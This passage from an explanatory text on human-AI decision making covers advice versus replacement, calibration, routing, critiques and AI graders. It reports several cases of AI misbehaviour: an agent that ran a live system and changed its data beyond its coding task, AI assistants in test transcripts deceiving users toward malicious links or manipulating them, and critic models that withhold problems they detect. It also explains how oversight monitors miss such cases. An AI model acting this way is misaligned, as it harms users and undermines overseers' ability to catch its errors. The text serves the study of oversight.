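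These beginners had been overconfident, and the cautious model led them to state less extreme probabilities. They did not learn which images deserved more certainty, and accuracy rose by only about three points in every group. The test took place in the same session, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasts. The distortion that helped here was the opposite of the one Vodrahalli and colleagues used. An office that wanted screeners to follow a strong model today and become better judges over time would have reason to raise the model's stated confidence for the first goal and lower it for the second.

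Altering advice also raises a question of honesty, which Li and colleagues discuss. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their altered advice can mislead people, and say the method is not currently suitable for practical use. An office could not easily solve the problem by telling its staff, because when Li and colleagues warned people that a model was overconfident, people followed it less, even when it was right. Exaggeration may therefore work only while it is secret, and secrecy is hard to justify when a judge or a child-welfare officer has to explain a decision to the person it affects. Staff who found out would also have reason to doubt the office's honest scores.

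*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* proposes keeping the model's calibrated probability available and disclosing the purpose of any altered version. Neither experiment tested whether an alteration still works once people know about it. Realigned scores and shortened lists of options don't depend on concealment, since an office can explain to its reviewers exactly how it produces them.

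## When advice does better or worse than replacement

Each of these views is right about some reviewers and some models, so an office has to work out which fits its own. Much depends on how the model's errors compare with the reviewer's. A reviewer who takes a score into account mixes its errors with her own, which dilutes both. Advice is best when the model falls between two extremes. If the model is precise and only slightly biased, she mostly dilutes a good estimate with a worse one, and the office would do better to use the score directly. If the model is badly biased, she would do better never to see the score.

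### A break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how wide that middle range can be. A screener estimates the risk that a child is in danger. Her estimates are right on average but scatter around the true risk with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The model's scores scatter by only 5 points, but a constant error adds b points to every score. When she sees a score, she averages it with her own estimate.

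Mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Averaging halves each error, which divides its square by four. If her errors are independent of the model's, the three arrangements have these mean squared errors:

reviewer alone = 100

replacement = b² + 25

advice = 0.25(b² + 25) + 25.

Replacement is best when b is below about 2.9, advice is best between 2.9 and 16.6, and the reviewer alone is best above that.

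Assuming that the errors are independent is optimistic, because a misleading old report in the file could push both estimates the same way. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error of advice rises by 12.5, and advice is best only between 5 and 15.

| Model's bias (points) | Reviewer alone | Replacement | Advice, independent errors | Advice, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
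| 5 | 100 | 50 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 125 | 56.3 | 68.8 |
| 15 | 100 | 250 | 87.5 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 425 | 131.3 | 143.8 |

With a bias of 10, the model is less accurate than the screener, but its advice still removes almost half of her error if their errors are independent. Lower accuracy than the staff is therefore not enough reason for an office to switch its model off.

The result also depends on how much weight the screener gives the score. Giving it less weight reduces the harm from a biased model, but also the benefit from a good one. If errors are independent and she gives the model 80% of the weight, which would be ideal if it had no bias, advice is the best arrangement for any bias up to 11.2. If she gives it 20%, advice is best for biases between 6.5 and 29.6.

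Averaging in fixed proportions is a fair approximation of how people combine advice with their own judgement. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to judge from a photograph how likely somebody was to be over 21, then showed them an AI system's verdict ("more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21") and asked them to judge again. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, participants moved furthest when the verdict contradicted a confident first judgement, as averaging would predict. A rule based on Bayes' theorem, under which confident people move less, fitted worse than two rules under which people move part of the way towards a belief consistent with the advice. But people who were already more than about 62% sure that somebody was over 21 hardly moved when the system agreed. People may respond differently to a percentage than to a two-way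 verdict.

### When the reviewer shares the bias or notices it

The calculation assumed that the screener's own estimates have no bias. If her estimates are b points too high, like the model's, averaging the two leaves the whole bias in place. The errors become b² + 100 for the screener alone, b² + 25 for replacement and b² + 31.25 for advice, so replacement is best however large the bias is. A shared bias could arise if doctors who overlook heart failure in women use a model trained on their own diagnoses. If the screener has half the model's bias, advice is best when the model's bias is between 3.8 and 14.8 points. Even when replacement is the best of the three, it may still be a bad arrangement. With a shared bias of 20 points, its error is 425, and comparing the model's estimates with the staff's would not reveal the bias.

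A reviewer who notices the bias can give the model less weight. If w is the model's share, the error of advice is

w²(b² + 25) + 100(1 − w)²,

and the best w is 100/(b² + 125). That is 44% for a bias of 10 and 19% for a bias of 20. With independent errors and the best weight, advice always beats both alternatives. At a bias of 20 its error is 81, compared with 100 for the reviewer alone.

To choose that weight, she has to know roughly how large the bias is, but most people in the photograph experiment did not notice that their model was miscalibrated. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

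If somebody tells her the exact bias, she can subtract it from every score, but the office can do the same without her. Replacing her with the corrected scores gives an error of 25, lower than the 31.25 from averaging those scores with her estimates.

### Errors that a new threshold repairs

An office that uses a model only to decide which cases to act on may not need to correct the model's scores. Suppose it has three groups of 100 cases, with true risks of 20%, 40% and 60%, and the model scores them at 40%, 60% and 80%. If an unnecessary visit is as bad as failing to visit a child who needed it, a visit is right when the true risk is above 50%.

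Under replacement with a cut-off of 50%, the office visits the second and third groups. It makes 20 mistakes in the first group, 60 in the second and 40 in the third, for a total of 120. Once it discovers the shift, it can raise the cut-off to 70% and visit only the third group, which reduces the total to 100, the lowest possible with these scores. A reviewer who trusts the scores still sends an investigator for each file in the second group, because each is marked 60%.

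This reverses the result of the break-even calculation, in which a 20-point bias made replacement by far the worst arrangement. An automatic cut-off only requires scores in the right order, since the office can place it anywhere, but a person who reads a score as a probability needs the number to be accurate. The reversal depends on somebody having found the shift. Until then, both arrangements make the same mistake, though a reviewer with other evidence might avoid some of it. Once the shift is found, the office could correct the displayed scores as well as the cut-off. The danger is that developers will adjust an automatic cut-off, see decisions improve, and leave the old numbers on the reviewers' screens.

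When an office knows that its scores are unreliable but not in which direction, Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, propose choosing the cut-off with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most the office could lose compared with the best cut-off in hindsight. In their example, a treatment helps a sick patient 19 times as much as it harms a healthy one, so it is worthwhile above a risk of 5%, and the office must decide whether to treat patients who score 4%. Suppose the scores could be off by ten percentage points, so that these patients' true risk is between 0% and 14%. If the harm to one healthy patient counts as 1, treating 1,000 of them would gain 1,800 at the top of that range and lose 1,000 at the bottom. Treating them therefore has the smaller worst-case regret, and the cut-off should be below 5%. When the two kinds of mistake are about equally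 harmful, the usual cut-off remains the best. Rothblum and Yona tested the method on risk predictions for patients with brain injuries and found realistic situations in which the more cautious cut-off improved decisions.

No single cut-off can correct a bias that affects one group if the model's output does not identify the group. Confidence routing had this problem with families new to the county. Suppose the scores are right for city families and 20 points too high for country ones. A family scored at 60% then has a true risk of 60% in the city, where a visit is right, and 40% in the country, where it is not. Investigators will visit both families if the cut-off is below 60% and neither if it is above. With 100 country families at each of the three risk levels, a cut-off of 50% leads to 120 mistakes about them, the same number as never visiting any of them, and a slightly larger bias could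 make the model worse than that. Rothblum and Yona point out that calibrating a model within each group protects against this.

If the office records where each family lives, it can use cut-offs of 50% for the city and 70% for the country. If only the reviewer knows where a family lives, advice has an advantage over replacement, as long as she knows about the bias or has other evidence against the score. The Allegheny screeners corrected for wrong scores, but the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, who did not know the model was biased, did not.

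### Overlapping evidence

The break-even calculation took the correlation between errors as given. Amin and colleagues derive it from the evidence available to the reviewer and the model. In their theory, many small clues bear on a case. The reviewer sees some, the model uses some, and each bases its estimate on the average of its own clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's clues that the reviewer has already seen.

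The theory splits the benefit of advice into two parts, the value of the information that is new to the reviewer minus a penalty for using the model's output badly. Its reviewer makes one mistake. She knows how reliable each source is but treats the two as independent, so she counts shared clues twice. Let p, r and m be the precision (1 divided by the variance) of what everyone knows before reading the file, of the reviewer's evidence and of the model's, and let T be their sum. Her mean squared error with advice is then

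1/T + 2λm/T².

The second term is the loss from overlap, which is zero when λ is zero. If less than half of the model's evidence overlaps with hers, advice always improves on her unaided judgement. If more than half does, advice helps only when m is greater than (p + r)(2λ − 1). Advice is never the best arrangement when the overlap exceeds 1/2 + r/(2(p + r)).

The table applies these formulas to a case where p equals r. It gives the model's precision as a multiple of the reviewer's.

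| Overlap | Reviewer alone is best | Advice is best | Replacement is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | never | below 2.6 | above 2.6 |
| 67% | 0.7 or less | 0.7 to 1.1 | above 1.1 |
| 85% | 1 or less | never | above 1 |

Amin and colleagues conclude that, as models improve, replacing reviewers must eventually lead to better decisions than advising them, unless people learn to use the models better. A reviewer who correctly allowed for the overlap between their own judgment and the model's advice would always do better with the model than either would alone, provided that each had something to add. The researchers therefore recommend training models to predict what reviewers miss, even if that adds little to the models' own accuracy.

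The theory also explains the break-even example with correlated errors. The model in that example is four times as precise as the screener, and a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an overlap of 25%. Since the screener has only a quarter as many clues as the model, the model already has all of hers. If the model had no bias, the ideal weight on her estimate would therefore be zero. When the bias is between 5 and 15 points, she improves the decision only because her estimate does not share that bias.

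Amin and colleagues leave out this benefit because they assume that both sources are right on average, which is unrealistic for a model that nobody has checked. A constant bias in the model would affect decisions more when the model replaces the reviewer than when it advises them, so it would widen the range of conditions in which a reviewer is worth having. The assumption that people double count has better support, since it fitted the radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied. But those radiologists also gave the model too little weight, whereas the reviewer in the theory gives it the full weight an independent source would deserve.

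The theory also predicts that overlap will stay about the same as models improve, because a better model draws more clues from the same pool. This is plausible for a screening tool restricted to county records, but it would stop being true if developers added recordings of the calls, which contain much of the information screeners now contribute. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to later research.

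### A guarantee for reviewers who cannot judge the model

A reviewer may not know how reliable a new model is. She can compare its predictions with her own on as many cases as she likes, but she may have to wait years for the outcomes. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when she can still be sure of benefiting from the model. They look for a rule for using its predictions that never does worse on average than her own judgement, and sometimes does better, for every level of model quality she considers possible.

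Such a rule exists if the model's predictions follow the truth to at least a known minimum degree and its errors have zero or negative correlation with hers. She works out what she would expect the model to predict given her own estimate, then moves that estimate by a small fraction of the gap between the expected and actual predictions. With negative correlation, the gap reliably points towards the truth. Negative correlation also helps in the break-even example, where a correlation of −0.5 would subtract 12.5 from the error of advice. Advice would then beat replacement at every level of bias, even zero.

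If the errors may be positively correlated, the guarantee for this kind of rule requires that

γ < δ × (noise in her estimates ÷ total variance of her estimates),

where γ is the largest covariance that she thinks the two errors might have, and δ is the smallest covariance that she thinks the model might have with the truth. An expert's estimates contain little noise, so even a slight tendency to make the same mistakes as the model can remove her guarantee. She might still benefit from the model, but she couldn't be sure of it in advance.

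Byun and Wilder found that the favourable condition is rare. They compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, using 7,383 forecasts from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 on the experiments. The ForecastBench figure probably exaggerates how much the forecasters had in common, because two forecasters who both answer 50% to a yes-or-no question make the same error whatever happens.

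Asking the models to reason differently from people seldom solved the problem. Of 12 combinations of prompt and task, only asking for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments made the correlation negative. That prompt raised the mean squared error of the model's own predictions from 0.029 to 0.035, but adding them to people's forecasts reduced the forecasts' error by about 6%. Recalibrating people's forecasts had already halved that error before any model was added.

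The guarantee also assumes that errors average to zero. A constant bias doesn't affect correlation, so a model that scored every file 20 points too high could meet the condition and still mislead the reviewer. She could detect the bias by comparing the model's average score with her own average estimate, but only if she had reason to trust her own. The guarantee is also only relative to her unaided judgement, so replacement might still be better than advice.

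Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, make the stronger claim that above a critical correlation, no rule based on the person's and the model's answers and confidence can beat the more accurate of the two. This broadly agrees with the other results, but an office should not use their formula for this correlation, because they derive it for people and models that do little better than chance. When both are right 80% of the time, the simplified formula gives a limit of 0.8 and the full one gives 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1.

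### Conditions for synergy

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives conditions for complementarity, also called synergy, without making assumptions about bias, probability distributions or how people reason. It sorts cases by whether the person's first answer, the model's answer and the final decision were right. If people never abandon an answer on which they and the model agree, they achieve complementarity if and only if their final decisions after a disagreement are right more often than wrong, both in cases where they keep their own answer and in cases where they switch to the model's. A more general version of the result allows for people who sometimes change an agreed answer.

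These conditions follow from counting, so they hold for any model, however biased. But they are of little use for prediction, because an office can check them only after watching its reviewers use the model.

Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven sets of clinical decisions in which doctors answered first, saw a model's answer and then made a final decision. The table uses their counts to show accuracy and how doctors responded when either their first answer or the model's was right, but not both.

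| Task | Doctor alone | Model alone | Doctor with advice | Kept own right answer | Switched to model's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Bowel inflammation, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
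| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

Doctors who received the model's advice did better than unaided doctors on all seven tasks, but they did better than the model alone on only the last three. On those three, the unaided doctors were already more accurate than the model. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found gains on tasks of this kind.

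Campagner and colleagues report counts suggesting that doctors fell behind the model in the four tasks without synergy mainly because they ignored it when it was right. They call these failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong model makes people less willing to correct it, but doctors who were right at first kept their answer at least 84% of the time when the model was wrong. On the knee scans, doctors switched to only 16% of the model's right answers. Switching to about a third, without accepting any more wrong ones, would have been enough to match the model.

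The evidence is a limited test of real products because researchers simulated the model in five of the seven tasks. The two real systems, for spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, both produced synergy. Some of the differences are also small. Out of 4,480 answers on bowel inflammation, the advised doctors got only 21 fewer right than the model, which could easily be chance.

### What a deployer has to measure

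An office can estimate most of the quantities in these results from one set of files with known outcomes. Reviewers judge every file without the score, then see the score and judge again.

The average error of the first estimates and of the model's scores shows whether either is biased, and whether both are biased in the same direction. The office needs these averages for each group it can identify as well as overall, because a new cut-off is the right response only if the bias is the same for everyone. It also needs the size of the errors that remain after subtracting these averages, and the correlation between them. Nobody can observe one family's true risk, so the office has to measure errors against what happened. This adds the same amount to the mean squared error of all three arrangements, so their ranking does not change, but it makes the errors look more correlated than they are.

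The second estimates show how far reviewers move towards the score, and so how much weight they give it. The office should also count how often reviewers accept the model's answers when they are right and when they are wrong. Reviewers who reject most of the correct answers may gain more from training than from a better model, while those who accept most of the wrong answers may be better off not seeing the score.

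Comparing advice with replacement depends only on the files where the reviewer's final decision differs from the model's, and there may be few of them. If the two differ on 30 of 200 files, either the reviewer or the model has to be right on at least 21 of the 30 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At that rate, the office would need about 2,000 files to find 30 such disagreements in a group that makes up a tenth of all cases.

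## Evidence from people who check AI outputs

Known outcomes are even harder to get when people review the output of an AI system. A child-welfare office can learn from later records what happened to many of its families, but somebody has to research a chatbot's sentence to find out whether it is true. AI companies pay people to make such judgements and train models on the results, so a reviewer who approves a false sentence may help teach the next model to write similar ones. A second AI system can often check the sentence more accurately than the reviewer can. AI-assisted oversight, in which people judge AI systems with the help of other AI systems, therefore tends to combine two conditions that made advice a poor choice elsewhere: the model is often better than the reviewer, and both work from much the same evidence.

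### Fact-checking a chatbot

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied this problem using 1,918 sentences that the company's Gemini chatbot had written for real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

Their AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded the badly formatted runs. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave it. For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs gave the verdict "accurate", the answer was "accurate" with 61% confidence. These confidence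 figures roughly matched how often the answers were right.

The researchers also had 475 people from an online panel, not selected for skill at fact-checking, check the sentences without help. Individually, people were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the five or so who saw each sentence was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%), compared with 87.7% for the AI.

Confidence routing did better than either. The AI decided the sentences where its confidence was above 62%, and the majority vote decided the other 280. Together they were right 89.3% of the time. On those 280 sentences, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%, so using the vote corrected a net 30 sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably inflates the accuracy slightly, though a range of other thresholds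 below 74% also beat the AI alone.

Without routing, people who judged every sentence with the AI's help were more accurate than people without it but less accurate than the AI. Letting the AI judge the whole set alone would have been better than having it advise people, as in most of the experiments where the model was stronger than its users.

### Evidence without a verdict

People still judged the 280 difficult sentences and were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so the researchers tested whether the AI could help them, even though people were already more accurate than it was on these sentences. They compared unaided people with nine other groups. Eight of these each saw a different part of the AI's report, and the ninth saw two reports arguing for opposite verdicts. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one. The table gives the accuracy of individual answers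 for some of the groups.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing reports | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

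(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

The report with reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. When the AI's verdict on a sentence was wrong, people who were told in words and figures that its confidence was low still did significantly worse than unaided people, even though the figure was roughly calibrated. This was true whether the confidence came with the full report or with the verdict alone. A verdict without reasoning or confidence also seemed to lower accuracy on these sentences, but that difference could be due to chance.

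So calibrated confidence did not prevent over-reliance, at least when the confidence was low. After reading a well-argued report that concludes "accurate", people may find it hard to treat that conclusion as little better than a coin toss, even when the stated confidence is that low.

The quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The AI can reach a wrong verdict by misreading good quotations, and a person who sees only the quotations may read them correctly. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates their measure of over-reliance, because they sort sentences by the AI's final verdict rather than by the quality of what people saw.

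The advantage of quotations over no help had a p-value of 0.023, but this was one of nine such comparisons, so chance may partly explain why quotations did best. Quotations were also not significantly better than most of the other forms of help. To get enough answers for a majority vote, the researchers repeated the quotation condition with 264 people. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%.

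That figure is two points higher than the one for routing with unaided people, but the quotations may not explain the whole difference. The unaided people had done the task near the start of the project, while the repeat was open to anyone who had taken part before, so some people in the repeat had already had practice.

### Practice, pay and attitudes

A later round of experiments shows how much practice could matter. Unaided individuals drawn from the same pool were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. They may have learned, or the weaker ones may have stopped signing up. The AI's help no longer improved on what they could do alone:

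| Who decided the 280 sentences | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|
| Practised people, unaided | 90.3% |
| Practised people with quotations | 90.5% |
| Practised people with the full report and confidence | 88.9% |

Individually, people who saw the full report and confidence were right on 70.0% of the difficult sentences, and unaided people were right on 74.1%. The two rounds are not directly comparable because the later one collected fewer answers per sentence, but unaided people's accuracy rose most of the way to 91.3% once they had practice. A company that tests an assistant on new staff could easily keep using it long after it has stopped helping.

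Paying people for accuracy did not stop them from over-relying on the AI. In a separate experiment, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus raised unaided people's accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided people offered the same bonus. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, money reduced people's deference slightly, but those people could choose not to consult the model.

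*Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which people corrected an AI system's labels on tables of emissions data. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. The system's accuracy on the first three tables had no effect on how people treated the next seven, which suggests that reviewers may not quickly learn how far to trust a new model.

### A wider range of tasks

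In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether routing would succeed again on 1,886 items from nine sources. The items included factual questions, logic puzzles, graduate-level science, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. It answered each item 20 times, stating its confidence with each answer. The researchers also collected answers from 420 people, who could search the internet. This study and the fact-checking study are not fully independent, because Rishub Jain, a lead author of the fact-checking study, also directed this one.

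The researchers dropped one set of factual questions because the AI got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the remaining items to recalibrate the confidence figures and choose thresholds, and measured accuracy on the other 952. This is a stricter test than the fact-checking study's, and the result was much weaker. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, people's majority answers 49.9% and the best form of routing 69.3%. Routing's gain over GPT-5-mini alone was 0.4 points, or about four items. The study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it cannot show whether routing helped.

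People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on 8.9% of the items. An office that always knew which of them to believe could have reached about 78% accuracy. People could therefore have improved accuracy a little, but routing achieved almost none of that gain.

### Why routing worked in one study and not the other

Routing low-confidence cases to people can fail because the AI's confidence does not reveal its mistakes, or because people do no better than the AI on those cases. Both problems occurred in these studies. The table compares the two studies and uses majority votes for the human results. In the first study, the low-confidence cases are the 280 sentences. In the second, they are 191 items, which Xu and colleagues chose by taking the lowest-confidence items from each source.

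| | Fact-checking | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence cases, as a share of all cases | 15% | 12% |
| Share of all the AI's mistakes that they contained | about 47% | about 23% |
| AI's accuracy on them | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People's accuracy on them | 71.3% | 35.2% |

(The last two figures for the mixed tasks come from the 122 low-confidence items in the test set.)

In the fact-checking study, a small set of sentences contained nearly half of the AI's mistakes. In the other study, more than three quarters of GPT-5-mini's mistakes fell outside the set of 191 items. This is partly because the model made so many mistakes that 191 items could have contained at most about 39% of them. But its confidence was also of limited use in separating correct answers from mistakes. Before recalibration, the mean squared gap between its confidence and the outcome was 0.211, only slightly better than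 the 0.214 it would have scored by stating 68.9% for every item.

Recalibrating with isotonic regression (explained in the next section) reduced the error to 0.174. At that level, about four fifths of the variation in whether the AI was right was still unexplained.

The limits of recalibration are clearest on the deception transcripts, where people and GPT-5-mini judged whether an assistant's behaviour was suspicious. GPT-5-mini was right on about 77% of the 306 transcripts, but its confidence was higher on a right answer than on a wrong one only about half the time, no better than chance. Recalibration cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 25 percentage points to about 5, but it left the scores like those of model A in the ten-file example, which gave every file 50%. No threshold could have picked out the transcripts that needed human review, even though the smaller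 gap would look like a success in a calibration report.

People and the AI often made different mistakes on these transcripts. In one set, people noticed when an assistant was manipulating someone into revealing a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links that people took for teaching materials. Xu and colleagues suggest sending cases of social manipulation to people and technical threats to the AI. This would at least avoid relying on a confidence score that carries no information. However, they found the pattern by reading the disagreements afterwards, so it would need to be tested on new transcripts.

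Across the mixed tasks, people struggled with the same items as the AI. Their accuracy was 49.9% overall but 35.2% on the low-confidence items. A person with a search engine can often check a doubtful sentence about lakes or vitamins, but can do much less with a chemistry problem that the AI couldn't solve. Both studies used members of the public, and experts might have done better on the science questions.

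### Two answers or many small questions

Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the low-confidence items. In one condition, 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised the accuracy of individual answers from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. The accuracy of majority votes rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

Most of the gain came from items that the AI had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items it had answered wrongly, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, because people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the AI was wrong. On average, the advice did not make people less accurate on those items than they would have been alone, but it gave them little help in catching the AI's mistakes, which is what an overseer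 is there to do.

The average doesn't show that suggestions made answers worse on some items. On 15 items, both suggestions were wrong, and people who saw them answered incorrectly although the unaided majority had answered correctly. Many of these were tedious tasks, such as working through nested logical expressions, where it is tempting to accept a suggestion and stop. On 24 other items, people accepted a correct suggestion where the unaided majority had been wrong. These were often questions about long stories, where people knew from the AI's answer what to look for and could check it against the text.

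In another condition, GPT-5-mini broke each item into about nine smaller questions, answered those it had high confidence in, passed the rest to people and then assembled a final answer. This worked for questions that required looking up several facts in turn, but it gave the wrong answer on all 17 low-confidence deception transcripts in the test set. In one of these, an AI tutor tried to persuade a user to click on a malicious link during a chat about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned the transcript into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of them was about whether the tutor was being deceptive, so people had no chance to report it.

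An AI system that divides a task into smaller questions also determines what the reviewer sees. Here the system answered nearly all of the small questions about deception with high confidence, but that confidence did not indicate whether the answers addressed the task.

### Critiques

An AI system can instead leave the whole task with the reviewer and point out possible flaws for her to check. In an early study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries of texts. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques.

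McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did the same for computer code. Their critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

The contractors thus helped mainly by removing false alarms, probably because it is easier to check whether a line contains a specific bug than to find a bug that nobody has mentioned. Adding a contractor would have helped a company a good deal if its engineers waste days on false leads, but only a little if its main worry is missed bugs.

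A reviewer who relies on critiques can also be misled when an answer receives none. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models can detect problems that they leave out of their critiques. A reviewer who assumes an answer is sound because the critic raised no problems is therefore over-relying on the critic, as is one who believes a critique describing a nonexistent bug.

Selected evidence is not always as harmless as the quotations in the fact-checking study. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which an adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with one such adviser than with two advisers arguing for opposite answers. When the adviser was human, judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence. The fact-checking AI's quotations may have been safe to show because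 it was trying to find the truth.

Giving the fact-checkers two AI reports, one arguing each side, did not help them. They did not over-rely on either report, but perhaps only because they ignored both. Jain and colleagues point out that the reports were long and that nobody had trained the AI to argue for a chosen side, so shorter reports from an AI trained to do this might help more.

The evidence on all these methods comes from experiments. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

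### Automated graders

Developers now commonly use one AI model to score the output of another. A person reads the scores before deciding which version of a chatbot to release or which of a thousand coding sessions to investigate. These scores are advice, like the score attached to a child-welfare file, and can be wrong in the same ways.

Some AI graders match people closely. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and three people judged whether answers from three AI systems met a list of criteria. The model agreed with the majority of the people on 89.3% of 1,152 judgements, and the people agreed with one another on 89.8%. The model and all three people ranked the systems in the same order, but the model's scores were on average 0.13 lower than those based on the people's judgements. A difference like this could change which answers reach a fixed pass mark.

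Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) measured larger differences. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, took 2,904 sessions in which AI agents wrote code, most with a deliberately inserted failure, and had 16 models rate the severity of the problem from 1 to 10. In one session, an agent told to fix a bug and write tests also ran a live system and changed its data. Apollo's reference score was 8. GPT-5.5 gave the session 7, Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2. An engineer who reviewed only sessions scored 7 or above would see this one if GPT-5.5 were the grader, but not if Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6 were.

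Miscalibration here causes harm before a reviewer makes any judgement, because it affects which cases she sees. Apollo also found that the models that ranked sessions best did not always give the scores closest to the reference, so a company should choose its grader based on whether it wants the 50 worst sessions or every session above a certain level.

Running the same model several times and averaging the scores did little to improve calibration, because averaging cancels random variation but leaves the bias. Averaging models from different companies worked better, since their biases partly offset one another. Models from the same company often made similar mistakes, with error correlations of up to 0.78 between pairs of Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. All these results are relative to reference scores produced by other AI models. Apollo's researchers checked 100 of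 those scores by hand and agreed with 99, but some shared bias could remain.

Graders can also favour particular systems. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI grader gave work that people had produced with GPT models an average score of 3.85, while human raters gave it 3.52. For work produced with Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. The AI grader scored both higher than the human raters did, but the difference was about twice as large for GPT (0.33) as for Claude (0.16). As a result, the gap between the two was 0.29 on the AI grader's scores and 0.12 on the human raters' scores.

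An overall average can hide this kind of error. *PsychAgent* (2026) compares Gemini 3's ratings of AI counsellors with a human rater's. The average difference was only 0.022 points, but Gemini 3 rated one counsellor 0.17 points lower than the human did and two others slightly higher.

*CARGO* (2026) found a more serious blind spot. Two AI annotators and an AI adjudicator checked 40 answers, including ten in which the researchers had corrupted a procedure, for example by deleting a step. The AIs judged all 30 uncorrupted answers correctly but caught only three of the corrupted ones, despite having written guidelines and a worked example of the fault. A reviewer who knew this could check the procedures herself and leave the rest to the AIs, but she could not identify this weakness from the overall accuracy of 82.5% alone.

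The two annotators in that test agreed almost perfectly with each other, which shows that agreement between graders can give little reassurance. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 AI graders on material in eight languages. On subjective questions, the graders agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58–66% as high as people's agreement with each other. Most of this gap disappeared on the one question with a verifiable answer. A panel of AI graders may therefore be least trustworthy when the truth is hard to establish, which is also when developers are most tempted to use one.

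*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that AI and human scores agreed best on a scale of 0 to 5 and worst on a scale of 0 to 10, although the best scale varied between tasks. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) cites earlier work that found that AI graders that state their confidence are overconfident.

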